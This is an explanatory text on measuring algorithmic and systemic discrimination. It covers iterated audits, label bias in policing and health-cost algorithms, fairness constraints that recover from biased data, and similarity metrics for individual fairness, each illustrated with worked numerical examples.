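Enforcing demographic parity can do better than this if it gives someone a reason to fix the underlying problem. A firm that had to hire equally from both groups might decide to pay for training in group B. In a later draft of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) cite a study of French chess by De Sousa and Niederle, which found that women's play improved across France, but not abroad, after a rule required teams to include a minimum number of women. The rule presumably gave clubs a reason to develop female players.

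### Iterated audits

To measure systemic discrimination, researchers have to follow the effects of one decision into the next. Bohren and colleagues call their method for this an iterated audit. They changed the experiments between versions of their paper. The December 2023 revision of the working paper reports three experiments. The published article (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) describes two newer field experiments, and the October 2024 draft gives numbers for these.

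The first iterated audit is in the 2023 revision. It builds on a study by the sociologist Devah Pager, who sent out matched pairs of applicants for entry-level jobs. Employers called back 34 percent of the white applicants but only 14 percent of equally qualified Black applicants. Bohren and colleagues then wrote résumés for applicants at the next stage of their careers. A third of the résumés with white names listed an entry-level job. In one set of résumés with Black names, the share was the same, as in an ordinary audit. In another set, it was only a sixth, roughly the rate that Pager's results implied.

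The researchers had 208 hiring managers each rate four of the résumés from 1 to 10 for how likely they were to hire the applicant. Black applicants with the reduced experience were rated 0.46 points lower on average than white applicants, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Changing only the name made a difference of 0.08 points, which was not statistically significant. The other 0.39 points came from the difference in experience (the sum is off by 0.01 because of rounding). The managers gave these ratings even though the researchers had told them about Pager's findings.

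These estimates are quite imprecise. The systemic part was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the margin of error for the direct part included a gap as large as the total. Imas (2023) registered the study as *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*, but the entry describes the managers' task in the past tense, so it may not show that the researchers had fixed the comparisons in advance.

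The first of the newer experiments, for which the October 2024 draft gives the numbers, looked at the same process with real vacancies. The researchers sent fictitious applications for sales jobs to five large American companies that sell cars or car parts. They chose this industry because an earlier study had found especially large racial gaps there, so the results don't describe a typical employer. These were the callback rates:

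| Applicant | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% |

Experience helped Black applicants most, but the employers' direct discrimination was also greatest against Black applicants without experience. A conventional audit of experienced applicants would have found a gap of only 4 points.

To estimate how many people would get that first job, Bohren and colleagues counted local vacancies and asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how often a callback leads to an offer. The managers put it at 55 percent for applicants without experience, and the median city had eight openings. If each application is independent, someone who applies for all eight has about a 70 percent chance of at least one offer with a white name and about a 45 percent chance with a Black name.

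The researchers calculated that in a city of that size, total discrimination in the second round of hiring is nearly twice the direct part. Systemic discrimination matters less where there are very few jobs, because hardly anyone gets experience, and where there are very many, because nearly everyone does. The researchers combined several sets of data rather than following real applicants from one job to the next, and the offer rates depend on what managers said they would do.

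In the other field experiment, researchers gave a large language model identical résumés with male or female names and had it write recommendation letters in science and engineering. The language differed by sex, as in earlier studies of letters written by people. The model described one man as "self-driven" and one woman as "diligent" with strong communication skills. Then 296 hiring managers rated candidates and suggested wages.

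The managers treated a man and a woman about equally when both had the same letter, with only the name and pronouns changed. When each had the letter written for their own sex, the managers suggested a wage 21 percent higher for the man. An audit that changed only the candidate's name would have cleared the managers of discrimination. However, people did not write these letters, and the size of the effect might be different with letters they had written.

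The cause would also be hard to find by searching the letters for biased words. Bohren and colleagues scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, independence and standing out, but these scores explained almost none of the gap. Removing such words from the data might therefore leave most of the problem in place.

### One experiment, opposite verdicts

In another experiment from the 2023 revision, the verdict depended on the reference qualification even though the researchers knew exactly how the disparity arose. They had 100 online workers count the zeros in tables of ones and zeros, and randomly assigned each worker to one of two groups with meaningless names. Then 300 other participants predicted how many tables each worker had solved. Their only evidence was a noisy signal that was, on average, one table too high for one group and one too low for the other. The participants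 knew about this bias and could earn money for a correct prediction.

Some participants could see which group a worker belonged to, and others couldn't. The table gives the average difference between the predictions for the groups, measured in the number of tables solved. A negative number means the group with the low signals got lower predictions.

| Participants | Comparing workers with the same productivity | Comparing workers with the same signal |
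|---|---|---|
| Could not see the group | −0.85 | 0.01 |
| Could see the group | −0.46 | 0.66 |

Participants who could see workers' groups favoured the group whose signals were biased downward, giving its members higher predictions than workers in the other group with the same signal. But this corrected only part of the bias, so these workers still got lower predictions than equally productive workers in the other group. If participants had been required to ignore group membership, direct discrimination would have disappeared, but the disadvantage would have nearly doubled.

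A full correction would have removed the gap, and participants had passed a test of whether they understood the bias. Bohren and colleagues suggest that the participants showed outcome bias, a tendency to credit a good result to the person even when one knows that circumstances helped. Another 400 participants did worse. They had to predict the workers' results using only the predictions of people who couldn't see the groups. The gap was 0.95 tables when the new participants couldn't see the groups either, and 1.04 when they could. They may have assumed that someone had already made the correction.

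People's expectations can also cause systemic discrimination before anyone assesses their work. In the last experiment of the 2023 revision, 100 participants chose how many tables to solve for pay from two companies. One company added 30 cents to the bonus of everyone in one group and took 30 cents from everyone in the other, while the second company treated the groups alike. Participants chose to do less work when they were in the penalised group, so the fair company also paid them about 12 cents (20 percent) less than the favoured group. Each extra table earned the same amount in either group, which suggests that discouragement affected participants' choices more than financial calculation did. Comparing equally productive workers at the fair company would not have revealed this discrimination.

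Gaps can also differ between strong and weak candidates. The October 2024 draft includes an experiment in which 501 hiring managers saw a worker's test result only if a recruiter had picked that worker. Recruiters had picked men far more often, so managers knew less about the women. Among workers with high scores, managers hired men 24 percentage points more often than women, and 9 of those points were systemic. Among workers with low scores, the gap was only 3 points, because the missing information hid bad results as well as good ones. This is a reason to test equalised odds separately for each outcome, as its definition requires, instead of averaging over everyone.

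### Is the choice a value judgement?

The choice of reference qualification determines how far back discrimination counts, and data can't settle that choice. A company can choose the signal and find no discrimination in any algorithm that ignores group membership, while a campaigner can choose a constant and find discrimination in every unequal rate. One could object that a measure that depends so much on the analyst's choice isn't really a measurement.

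The difficulty also arises in law, because rules against indirect discrimination, such as disparate impact, make an exception for legitimate aims. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes surveys in which people mostly judge a variable to be fair if it is relevant to the decision or makes predictions more accurate. But the paper points out that if every variable that predicts the outcome is legitimate, hardly anything counts as indirect discrimination. The certificate in the training example would easily pass such a test, even though the training behind it was so unequal.

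Bohren and colleagues accept that the analyst has to choose, but argue that every study of discrimination already involves this choice, usually unstated. A conventional audit is no more neutral than the alternatives, since it treats everything on a résumé as the applicant's own responsibility. They ask researchers to state their reference qualification and, where it helps, to use more than one. This seems right, at least for measurable questions, because two people could disagree about which row of the training table describes discrimination and still agree on every number in it.

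The October 2024 draft makes the choice more concrete. Researchers choose which decisions to study, such as a first job and a second one, and the reference qualification is whatever people bring with them from outside those decisions. How much discrimination in the first decision adds to the gap in the second is then a factual question. Bohren and colleagues mention two studies with different results. One attributed 75 percent of a racial disparity in home values to systemic discrimination, and the other found that a racial disparity in evictions was probably mostly due to direct discrimination.

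Some of the judgement is still needed. Suppose that women more often choose jobs with flexible hours, or ask for a raise less often, because of how they were brought up. Bohren and colleagues note that whether the resulting pay differences are discrimination is still debated, and their framework can include or exclude them. Choosing a constant also assumes that the groups had no relevant differences to begin with, which is more plausible for some decisions than for others.

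The wording of the definition also affects who is blamed. The 2023 revision said that a manager "exhibits" systemic discrimination even if the whole gap came from someone else's decisions. The 2024 draft says only that the discrimination arises at a certain point in the system. The newer wording is better because the firm in the training example did nothing to keep people in group B out of training.

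The choice is less arbitrary once the purpose of the result is clear. A court deciding whether the firm treated applicants unlawfully has good reason to compare people who could do the job equally well. A government deciding where to spend money on training needs to compare people who were equally able at 18. The government's comparison is usually harder because the firm's records contain certificates and perhaps the later performance of hires, but nothing about what anyone could have learned at 18.

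## Outcome labels that record past treatment

A court that compares people who could do a job equally well needs evidence of how well they did it. That evidence is usually an outcome label, such as a rating from a supervisor who may have treated the groups differently. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) use the term "label bias" for systematic error in such labels. Label bias is an inaccuracy in the record, but an accurate label can also reflect an injustice.

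This error affects both equalised odds and calibration because both formulas use the outcome, Y. An auditor wants the true outcome but has to use the recorded one, so both metrics measure how well the tool predicts what was recorded.

### A perfect predictor of police records

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people released from prison, and 200 people in each group reoffend. The police record a new offence for 40 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 80 percent in group B, and they never record an offence that didn't happen. A tool perfectly predicts who will have a new offence on record and flags those people as high-risk.

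| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reoffenders | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded reoffenders, all flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of recorded reoffenders flagged | 100% | 100% |
| Share of actual reoffenders flagged | 40% | 80% |

The tool flags every recorded reoffender and nobody else, so it satisfies equalised odds on the recorded outcomes. But among all people who reoffend, recorded or not, those in group B are twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

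The tool is also perfectly calibrated on the record, but among the people it doesn't flag, 13 percent of those in group A reoffend (120 of 920), compared with 5 percent in group B (40 of 840). A judge would be wrong to assume that a low score means the same thing in both groups.

Demographic parity does show a gap, because the tool flags 8 percent of group A and 16 percent of group B. But the tool would pass the four-fifths rule if the auditor counted not being flagged as the favourable decision, because the rates would then be 92 and 84 percent, a ratio of 91 percent.

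As in the training example, no calculation that uses only the records can identify the cause of the gap. Suppose instead that the police record 80 percent of reoffenders in both groups, but only 100 people in group A reoffend. The records again contain 80 people from group A and 160 from group B, so every metric gives the same result as before, even though the tool now flags 80 percent of actual reoffenders in each group.

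The conflict between metrics that Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova described depends on groups having different base rates, and label bias can create that difference. In the original example, the true base rate is 20 percent in both groups, but the recorded rates are 8 and 16 percent. The base rates in the COMPAS dispute were also rates of recorded reoffending. Neither ProPublica's metric nor Northpointe's could measure how much of the difference in base rates came from recording.

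### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to algorithms. It calls the thing being measured a construct, and the procedure for turning it into a number its operationalisation. Construct validity is how meaningful and useful the resulting numbers are as measurements of that construct.

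Validity differs from reliability, which means getting similar results from similar inputs. One measure of teachers' effectiveness, based on their students' test results, was plainly unreliable, since it gave a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A label such as an arrest or a medical bill can be reliable and still be a poor measure of crime or illness.

Several of the seven aspects of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe apply to labels. One is content validity, the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. COMPAS defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest.

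Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same construct. Checking for it can be falsely reassuring, because two tools that both use arrest data will tend to agree even if those data are flawed.

Predictive validity is more useful here. It means that the measurements predict related facts the model did not use, such as laboratory results for a health score. Developers usually test a model on new people but against the same label, which would not reveal bias in that label.

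### Arrests and offences

Jacobs and Wallach also argue that a tool that uses arrests in place of crimes can only make racist policing worse, but the evidence on arrests is more mixed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The researchers used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs.

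For violent crime, the bias can run in the opposite direction. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found that white offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for assault and robbery. One explanation they offer is that police put fewer resources into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. If so, police neglect of Black victims also makes Black offenders look less dangerous in the data.

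Arrest rates also varied a lot between places and types of offence. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the crimes, the size and even the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included. They concluded that arrests are a doubtful measure of violent offending, and that tools trained on arrest data may severely underestimate the risk from some offenders, such as sex offenders. Their results don't support applying a single correction for race everywhere.

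### Health costs and health needs

One case of label bias comes from health care. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used tool of this type at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The case is unusually well documented because the researchers obtained the tool's scores, its inputs and separate data on patients' health.

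The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Each year the tool gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool did not use race. Its outcome label was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year, used as a proxy for the need for care.

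The tool was well calibrated for costs but not for health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

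Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A tool that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' needs. Because all the patients had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

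An auditor who checked only demographic parity, which compares selection rates, might have wrongly concluded that the tool favoured Black patients. They made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold, so the tool selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for white patients.

To estimate how many Black patients the hospital should have selected, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That widely quoted figure depends on full knowledge of each patient's health, which no real tool has.

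A second exercise gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. This table describes the patients that each model placed in the top 3 percent:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
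| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call costs a reasonable choice of label. But they point out that these programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, so even an organisation interested only in savings might do better to predict avoidable costs.

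The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness. If Black patients have less access to care, this label probably still underestimates their needs, though by less than costs do.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3 percent, which is not significantly different, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent.

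The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and costs, keeping the same patients, features and training method. This excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. In 2019 they were still working on a better label for a later version of the tool.

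The study has changed how researchers check health models. For example, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites the use of costs as a prediction target and has reviewers consider whether a model's target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested what a developer could do if costs were the only label available. They trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 available predictors. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographic information and past costs. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

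Extra information normally improves predictions of the recorded label, but it can make predictions of the true outcome worse. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences. If people tend to continue as before, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may be more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests will learn to treat living in the heavily policed area as a sign of danger.

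Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, a developer should leave out a feature if, after controlling for the other features, its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. The developer can compute the first correlation but usually has to make an assumption about the second.

### Can a fairness constraint undo the bias?

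Although label bias is a reason to distrust fairness metrics, there is a good argument that enforcing one of them can correct for it. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a developer with badly biased labels can still find the rule that is most accurate for the true outcomes by choosing the one that best fits the biased data while satisfying equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is the half of equalised odds that covers people with the good outcome (Y = 1).

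Suppose a company has records on 3,000 workers from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group looks qualified on paper. In both groups, 90 percent of the workers who look qualified are good workers, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Supervisors rate group A correctly but record a random 60 percent of the good workers in group B as bad.

| | Workers | Actually good | Recorded as good |
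|---|---|---|---|
| A, look qualified | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| A, do not | 1,500 | 150 | 150 |
| B, look qualified | 500 | 450 | 180 |
| B, do not | 500 | 50 | 20 |

The best rule is to hire everyone who looks qualified. But a model trained on these records would hire nobody from group B, because rejecting the whole group contradicts only 200 of the group's records, while hiring those who look qualified contradicts 340 (320 workers the rule would hire who have bad ratings and 20 it would reject who have good ones).

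The company now requires equal opportunity, still using the biased records. The best rule passes because it selects 90 percent of the recorded good workers in each group: 1,350 of 1,500 in group A and 180 of 200 in group B. The supervisors' errors removed good workers from the record at random, so the proportion of recorded good workers who looked qualified stayed the same. The company can now reject all of group B only if it also rejects all of group A, which would contradict 1,700 records, compared with 640 for the best rule. The constraint therefore leads the company to the best rule, even though no one has estimated how biased the supervisors were.

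Full equalised odds would not have worked, because a company that enforced it would have to abandon the best rule. Among workers recorded as bad, that rule selects 10 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, so it appears to violate equalised odds. The rates differ because many of the group B workers recorded as bad are actually good.

Demographic parity holds in this example because the best rule selects half of each group. But it can fail if workers are missing from the records altogether. In an example from Blum and Stangl, the best rule should select half of group B, but half of the group's good candidates are absent from the data, so the rule appears to select only a third of the group.

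The result depends on the size of the groups and how well the features predict the outcome. Let r be group B's share of the data, η the error rate of the best rule, and ν the share of group B's good outcomes that are recorded as bad. If mislabelling is the only bias, the method works when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example, r is 0.25, η is 0.1 and ν is 0.6, so the left side is 0.53. If group B is no more than a quarter of the data and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the method works for any mislabelling rate below 100 percent. Group A then has enough accurate records to keep the model from rejecting everyone.

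When the two groups are the same size and the best rule is wrong 40 percent of the time, the condition becomes ν < 1/3. If the supervisors mislabel half the good workers in group B, the rule that best fits the records under equal opportunity rejects everybody in both groups.

Three other assumptions matter more in practice:

- **The groups have equal base rates.** If only a quarter of group B looked qualified, the best rule would select 90 percent of the good workers in group A and 75 percent in group B, even with perfect records. Equal opportunity would then rule it out. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they mention crimes that groups commit at similar rates and for which the police arrest them at very different rates.
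- **The features predict equally well in both groups.** The best rule must have the same error rate in each.
- **The labelling errors are random among the good workers in group B.** Suppose the supervisors mislabel 60 percent of the good workers who look qualified, but none of the others. The record then contains 180 good workers who look qualified and 50 who don't. The best rule selects 78 percent of them, compared with 90 percent in group A, so it fails the test.

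The police example also violates the last assumption. For the tool to predict perfectly which reoffenders the police would record, recording had to depend on something in the data, such as where people lived. Because of this dependence, the tool could satisfy equal opportunity when measured against police records and still flag 40 percent of actual reoffenders in one group and 80 percent in the other.

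Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed that the best rule's error rate can vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half. They also identified exactly when demographic parity succeeds in Blum and Stangl's setting. For other kinds of data, they proved a similar result for models that may decline to decide uncertain cases. The best such model must still satisfy equal opportunity on the true outcomes of the cases it decides.

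Sharma and Deshpande also considered repeated bias, such as when one biased decision provides the data for the next. If each round also removes some of group B's bad outcomes from the data, the method eventually fails. They say that their models of bias are too simple to represent historical and social biases accurately. The theorems still show that a metric computed on biased labels can be useful. But to rely on them, a company needs to know that the errors were close to random, which it can't establish from the biased records.

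### Estimating the size of the bias

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which deliberately changing good outcome labels to bad ones for a disadvantaged group harmed equal opportunity considerably more than removing members of the group from the training data. Even a small amount of mislabelling could have a sizeable effect.

Another experiment shows how a metric can improve while the real disparity grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes models that outline parts of an image, including some trained on photographs of faces. When label corruption rose from 50 to 75 percent, the performance gap between groups appeared to shrink from 11.4 to 10 percentage points, but the gap measured with correct labels grew from 5.5 to 17 points. The paper calls this the biased ruler effect and warns that closing the apparent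 gap could make the real one larger.

Outside an experiment, nobody has a full set of correct labels, but researchers can compare several imperfect ones. AEquity, a method described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, compares them by how readily a model can learn from each group's data. In the health-cost case, its developers found that 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. But the method can choose only among labels that somebody has already collected.

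Some labels are also missing, such as the job performance of rejected applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes keeping the real outcomes of accepted people, filling in the others with a model's predictions, and using the result to constrain estimates of the true disparity. This helps with missing outcomes but doesn't correct recorded ones that are wrong.

When the true outcome is unavailable, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions. They did this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Adding information about heavily policed areas made predictions of simulated offending worse under some assumptions and better under others. A developer could then consider which assumptions are realistic.

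Outside evidence can narrow the range. For example, one study used mobile phone movements to estimate how often drivers were speeding, and found that some neighbourhoods received more tickets than others for the same amount of speeding. In the police example, a survey of victims might suggest that the police record between 40 and 80 percent of the reoffenders in group A. The 80 people on record would then represent between 100 and 200 actual reoffenders, and the tool would flag between 40 and 80 percent of them.

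## Individual fairness and the similarity metric

Individual fairness doesn't use an outcome label, so it avoids the direct effect of label bias. But someone has to choose the similarity metric, and the features in that metric may result from past discrimination.

### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed this approach because a company can meet demographic parity while treating individuals badly. For example, a firm that wants to avoid a minority could deliberately hire its least qualified applicants, then use their poor results to justify hiring no more. The Lipschitz condition that Dwork and colleagues proposed is that, for any two people x and y,

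D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

- **M** is the decision procedure. It gives each person a probability of each possible outcome, and Mx stands for the probabilities it gives to person x.
- **D** is the distance between two people's probabilities (not the decision, as in earlier formulas). For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest choice is the difference between their chances of a yes.
- **d** is the similarity metric. It is 0 for two people who count as identical for the purpose of the decision, and close to 1 for two who are very different.

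*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) illustrates the condition with two college applicants from the same high school, who have similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the college considers wealth irrelevant, so the distance between the applicants is only 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. These probabilities differ by 0.2, far more than 0.01, so the algorithm violates the condition.

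Now suppose that the less wealthy applicant went to a different school that offered no advanced courses, and that the metric counts advanced courses. The distance between the applicants could rise to 0.25, and the same two scores would then pass because they differ by only 0.2. The applicant is no less able than before, but the metric counts the school's lack of advanced courses as a difference between the applicants.

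The condition limits differences in treatment but doesn't require any, so a college could satisfy it by giving every applicant the same chance of admission. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the organisation choose the procedure that best serves its own aims from among those that satisfy the condition. They show that a computer can find this procedure efficiently.

Dwork and colleagues write that the similarity metric would ideally capture the truth about who is similar, but in practice they expect it to be "society's current best approximation to the truth". They want it to be public and open to continual revision, and they imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They consider justifying the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They note that institutions already use metrics of this kind, such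 as credit scores, usually without publishing them.

### When groups are far apart

Dwork and colleagues showed that the earthmover distance between two groups determines whether individual fairness also guarantees demographic parity. If we picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the space of possible applicants, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Work here means the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels under the metric. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the earthmover distance equals the largest gap in selection rates that individual fairness allows.

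Their example is a lender that advertises a good loan to some people and a worse one to others. With 1,000 people, the numbers would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High credit scores | 810 | 10 |
| Low credit scores | 90 | 90 |

Suppose two people are at distance 0 if their credit scores are similar and at distance 1 otherwise. Ninety percent of group A has high scores, compared with 10 percent of group B. Matching one group's distribution of scores to the other's means moving 80 percent of the group a distance of 1, so the earthmover distance is 0.8. The lender can show the good loan to everyone with a high score and nobody else without violating individual fairness, so the loan reaches 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B.

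If the metric put high and low scorers only 0.3 apart, the earthmover distance would be 0.24, and the gap could be no more than 24 percentage points. If the lender showed the good loan to everyone with a high score, it would have to give people with low scores at least a 70 percent chance of seeing it.

The calculation is the same whether group B's low scores come from careless borrowing or from decades in which the government denied credit to group B's neighbourhoods. Dwork and colleagues list redlining among the practices that their definition prevents, but they acknowledge that it may fail when the groups are far apart under the similarity metric. A lender that wanted to avoid group B could replace the worse loan with an advertisement meant to drive customers away. It would then lose 90 percent of group B but only 10 percent of group A.

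Adding demographic parity doesn't solve the problem. Let h be the chance of seeing the good loan for people with high scores and l the chance for people with low ones. Parity requires 0.9h + 0.1l = 0.1h + 0.9l, which is true only if h = l, so the lender would have to ignore credit scores.

Dwork and colleagues suggest instead that similar people still be treated alike within each group, but that the requirement be relaxed between groups. Their method matches members of group B to members of group A, keeping the distance between matches as short as possible, and gives them the chances of the people they match. If, within group A, the lender still showed the good loan only to high scorers, a low scorer in group B would have an 89 percent chance of seeing it, and a low scorer in group A would have none. This achieves parity, but the low scorer in group A could reasonably ask why the other person's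 credit history deserves more allowance.

### Two assumptions about measured features

Whether that allowance is justified depends on how the measured features relate to the qualities that matter. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities on which a college would ideally base its decision, such as an applicant's potential, from the observed space, which contains what the college can measure, such as test scores. Individual fairness concerns similarity in the construct space, but an algorithm can only access the observed space.

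Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that people use to connect them. The first is "what you see is what you get", which means that the measured distance between any two people is close to the true one:

|d_true(x, y) − d_measured(x, y)| ≤ ε, for some small ε

In the example of the missing courses, the first assumption fails if the true distance is still 0.01, because the measured distance is 0.25. The second assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar abilities in the construct space, so large measured differences between them must come from how the measurements arose. Friedler and colleagues show that an algorithm can guarantee individual fairness only under the first assumption, and that guaranteeing equal treatment of groups requires the second.

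*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies this to bail, where the construct is offending and the observation is rearrest. Someone who makes the first assumption trusts the arrest record, while someone who makes the second believes the groups offend at the same rate even if their arrest records differ.

The two assumptions can both be true if they are about different constructs. In the earlier example of unequal training, the certificate measured job-readiness fairly well in both groups, and the groups had been equally able at 18. The assumption that what you see is what you get is therefore roughly true of job-readiness, and the assumption that the groups are equal is true of ability at 18. Friedler and colleagues raise the same issue when they consider at what point in life a college should measure intelligence. Choosing that point is much like choosing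 a reference qualification.

Many developers make the first assumption without discussing it. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), one of the most widely adopted definitions of individual fairness measures similarity by the distance between people's recorded features, leaving out the protected characteristic. Such a metric would count the advanced courses. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) adds that individual fairness depends on assumptions about what caused the features, and that enforcing it can leave in place bias that examining those causes would have revealed.

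### Adjusting the metric for disadvantage

The condition does not require anyone to use such a metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting it to allow for "potential that may be undeveloped because of unequal access to resources". The strongest members of a disadvantaged group would then count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, even if their measured results were lower. Some colleges had already done something similar by adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores.

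Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual and group fairness need not conflict. Binns considers an employer that, for the sake of group fairness, adjusts its algorithm to interview more women. A man who isn't invited complains that this is unfair to him as an individual, because women with very similar qualifications were invited. But whether the qualifications are similar depends on what it took to get them. Someone who took an exam in a second language may be more capable than someone with the same mark who took it in their first.

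In Binns's main example, an admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The panel can then treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. If the two groups' score distributions are identical except that the disadvantaged group's is 100 points lower throughout, this adjustment reduces the earthmover distance between them to zero. By Dwork's theorem, individual fairness then guarantees demographic parity. If the panel believes instead that the difference comes from applicants' own choices, it has no reason to adjust the metric or to demand parity.

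Binns's argument is a good reply to the claim that individual fairness must ignore history. In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) similarly argue that a metric should reflect ethically relevant differences between groups, although they say that metrics typically ignore protected characteristics. But the right adjustment is hard to find. An average adjustment of 100 points would be too much for an applicant who had private tutoring and too little for one whose school closed for half the year. A panel could use such details, but it often won't have them. The people in this dispute also usually disagree about what caused the gap, and Binns's argument removes the conflict only for those who agree.

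### Learning the metric

When nobody can specify a good similarity metric by hand, it may be possible to learn one from data. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) calls the lack of widely accepted metrics the main barrier to using individual fairness and proposes two methods for learning them.

One method starts with groups of examples that people consider comparable, such as a list of first names. It finds the ways in which the examples in each group differ, and constructs a metric that ignores those differences. The other method starts with people's judgements about pairs. Each person says whether two examples are comparable, and the method looks for distances that best explain the answers, assuming that

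P(judged comparable) = 2 / (1 + e^d)

Mukherjee and colleagues proposed two ways to learn a similarity metric from human judgements. The first takes groups of examples that people consider comparable and learns to ignore the differences within each group. It makes fuller use of good data, but if the examples in a group also differ in relevant ways, it learns to ignore those differences too. The second learns from pairs of examples that people have labelled comparable or not, and it copes better with noisy or inconsistent judgements. It models the probability that a pair is labelled comparable as 100 percent at distance 0, 54 percent at distance 1 and 9 percent at distance 3. Mukherjee and colleagues found that metrics learned in these ways improved fairness on three tasks prone to gender or racial bias.

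Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, collect judgements about which individuals deserve similar treatment, so nobody has to supply numerical distances. They represent these judgements as links in a graph. A model then learns a new description of each individual that reflects both the links and the similarities in the original data. They tested the method with human judgements on the COMPAS data and on data about violent crime in neighbourhoods, and concluded that it was practical.

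Either kind of judgement could teach a computer to disregard the missing advanced courses, but only if someone supplied examples of applicants who differ in this way and the judges knew that the school had not offered those courses. Dwork and colleagues expected machine learning to be most useful for comparing people within the same group. They thought that comparisons between groups might need human insight and knowledge of the field. Historical discrimination is most likely to distort these comparisons between groups.

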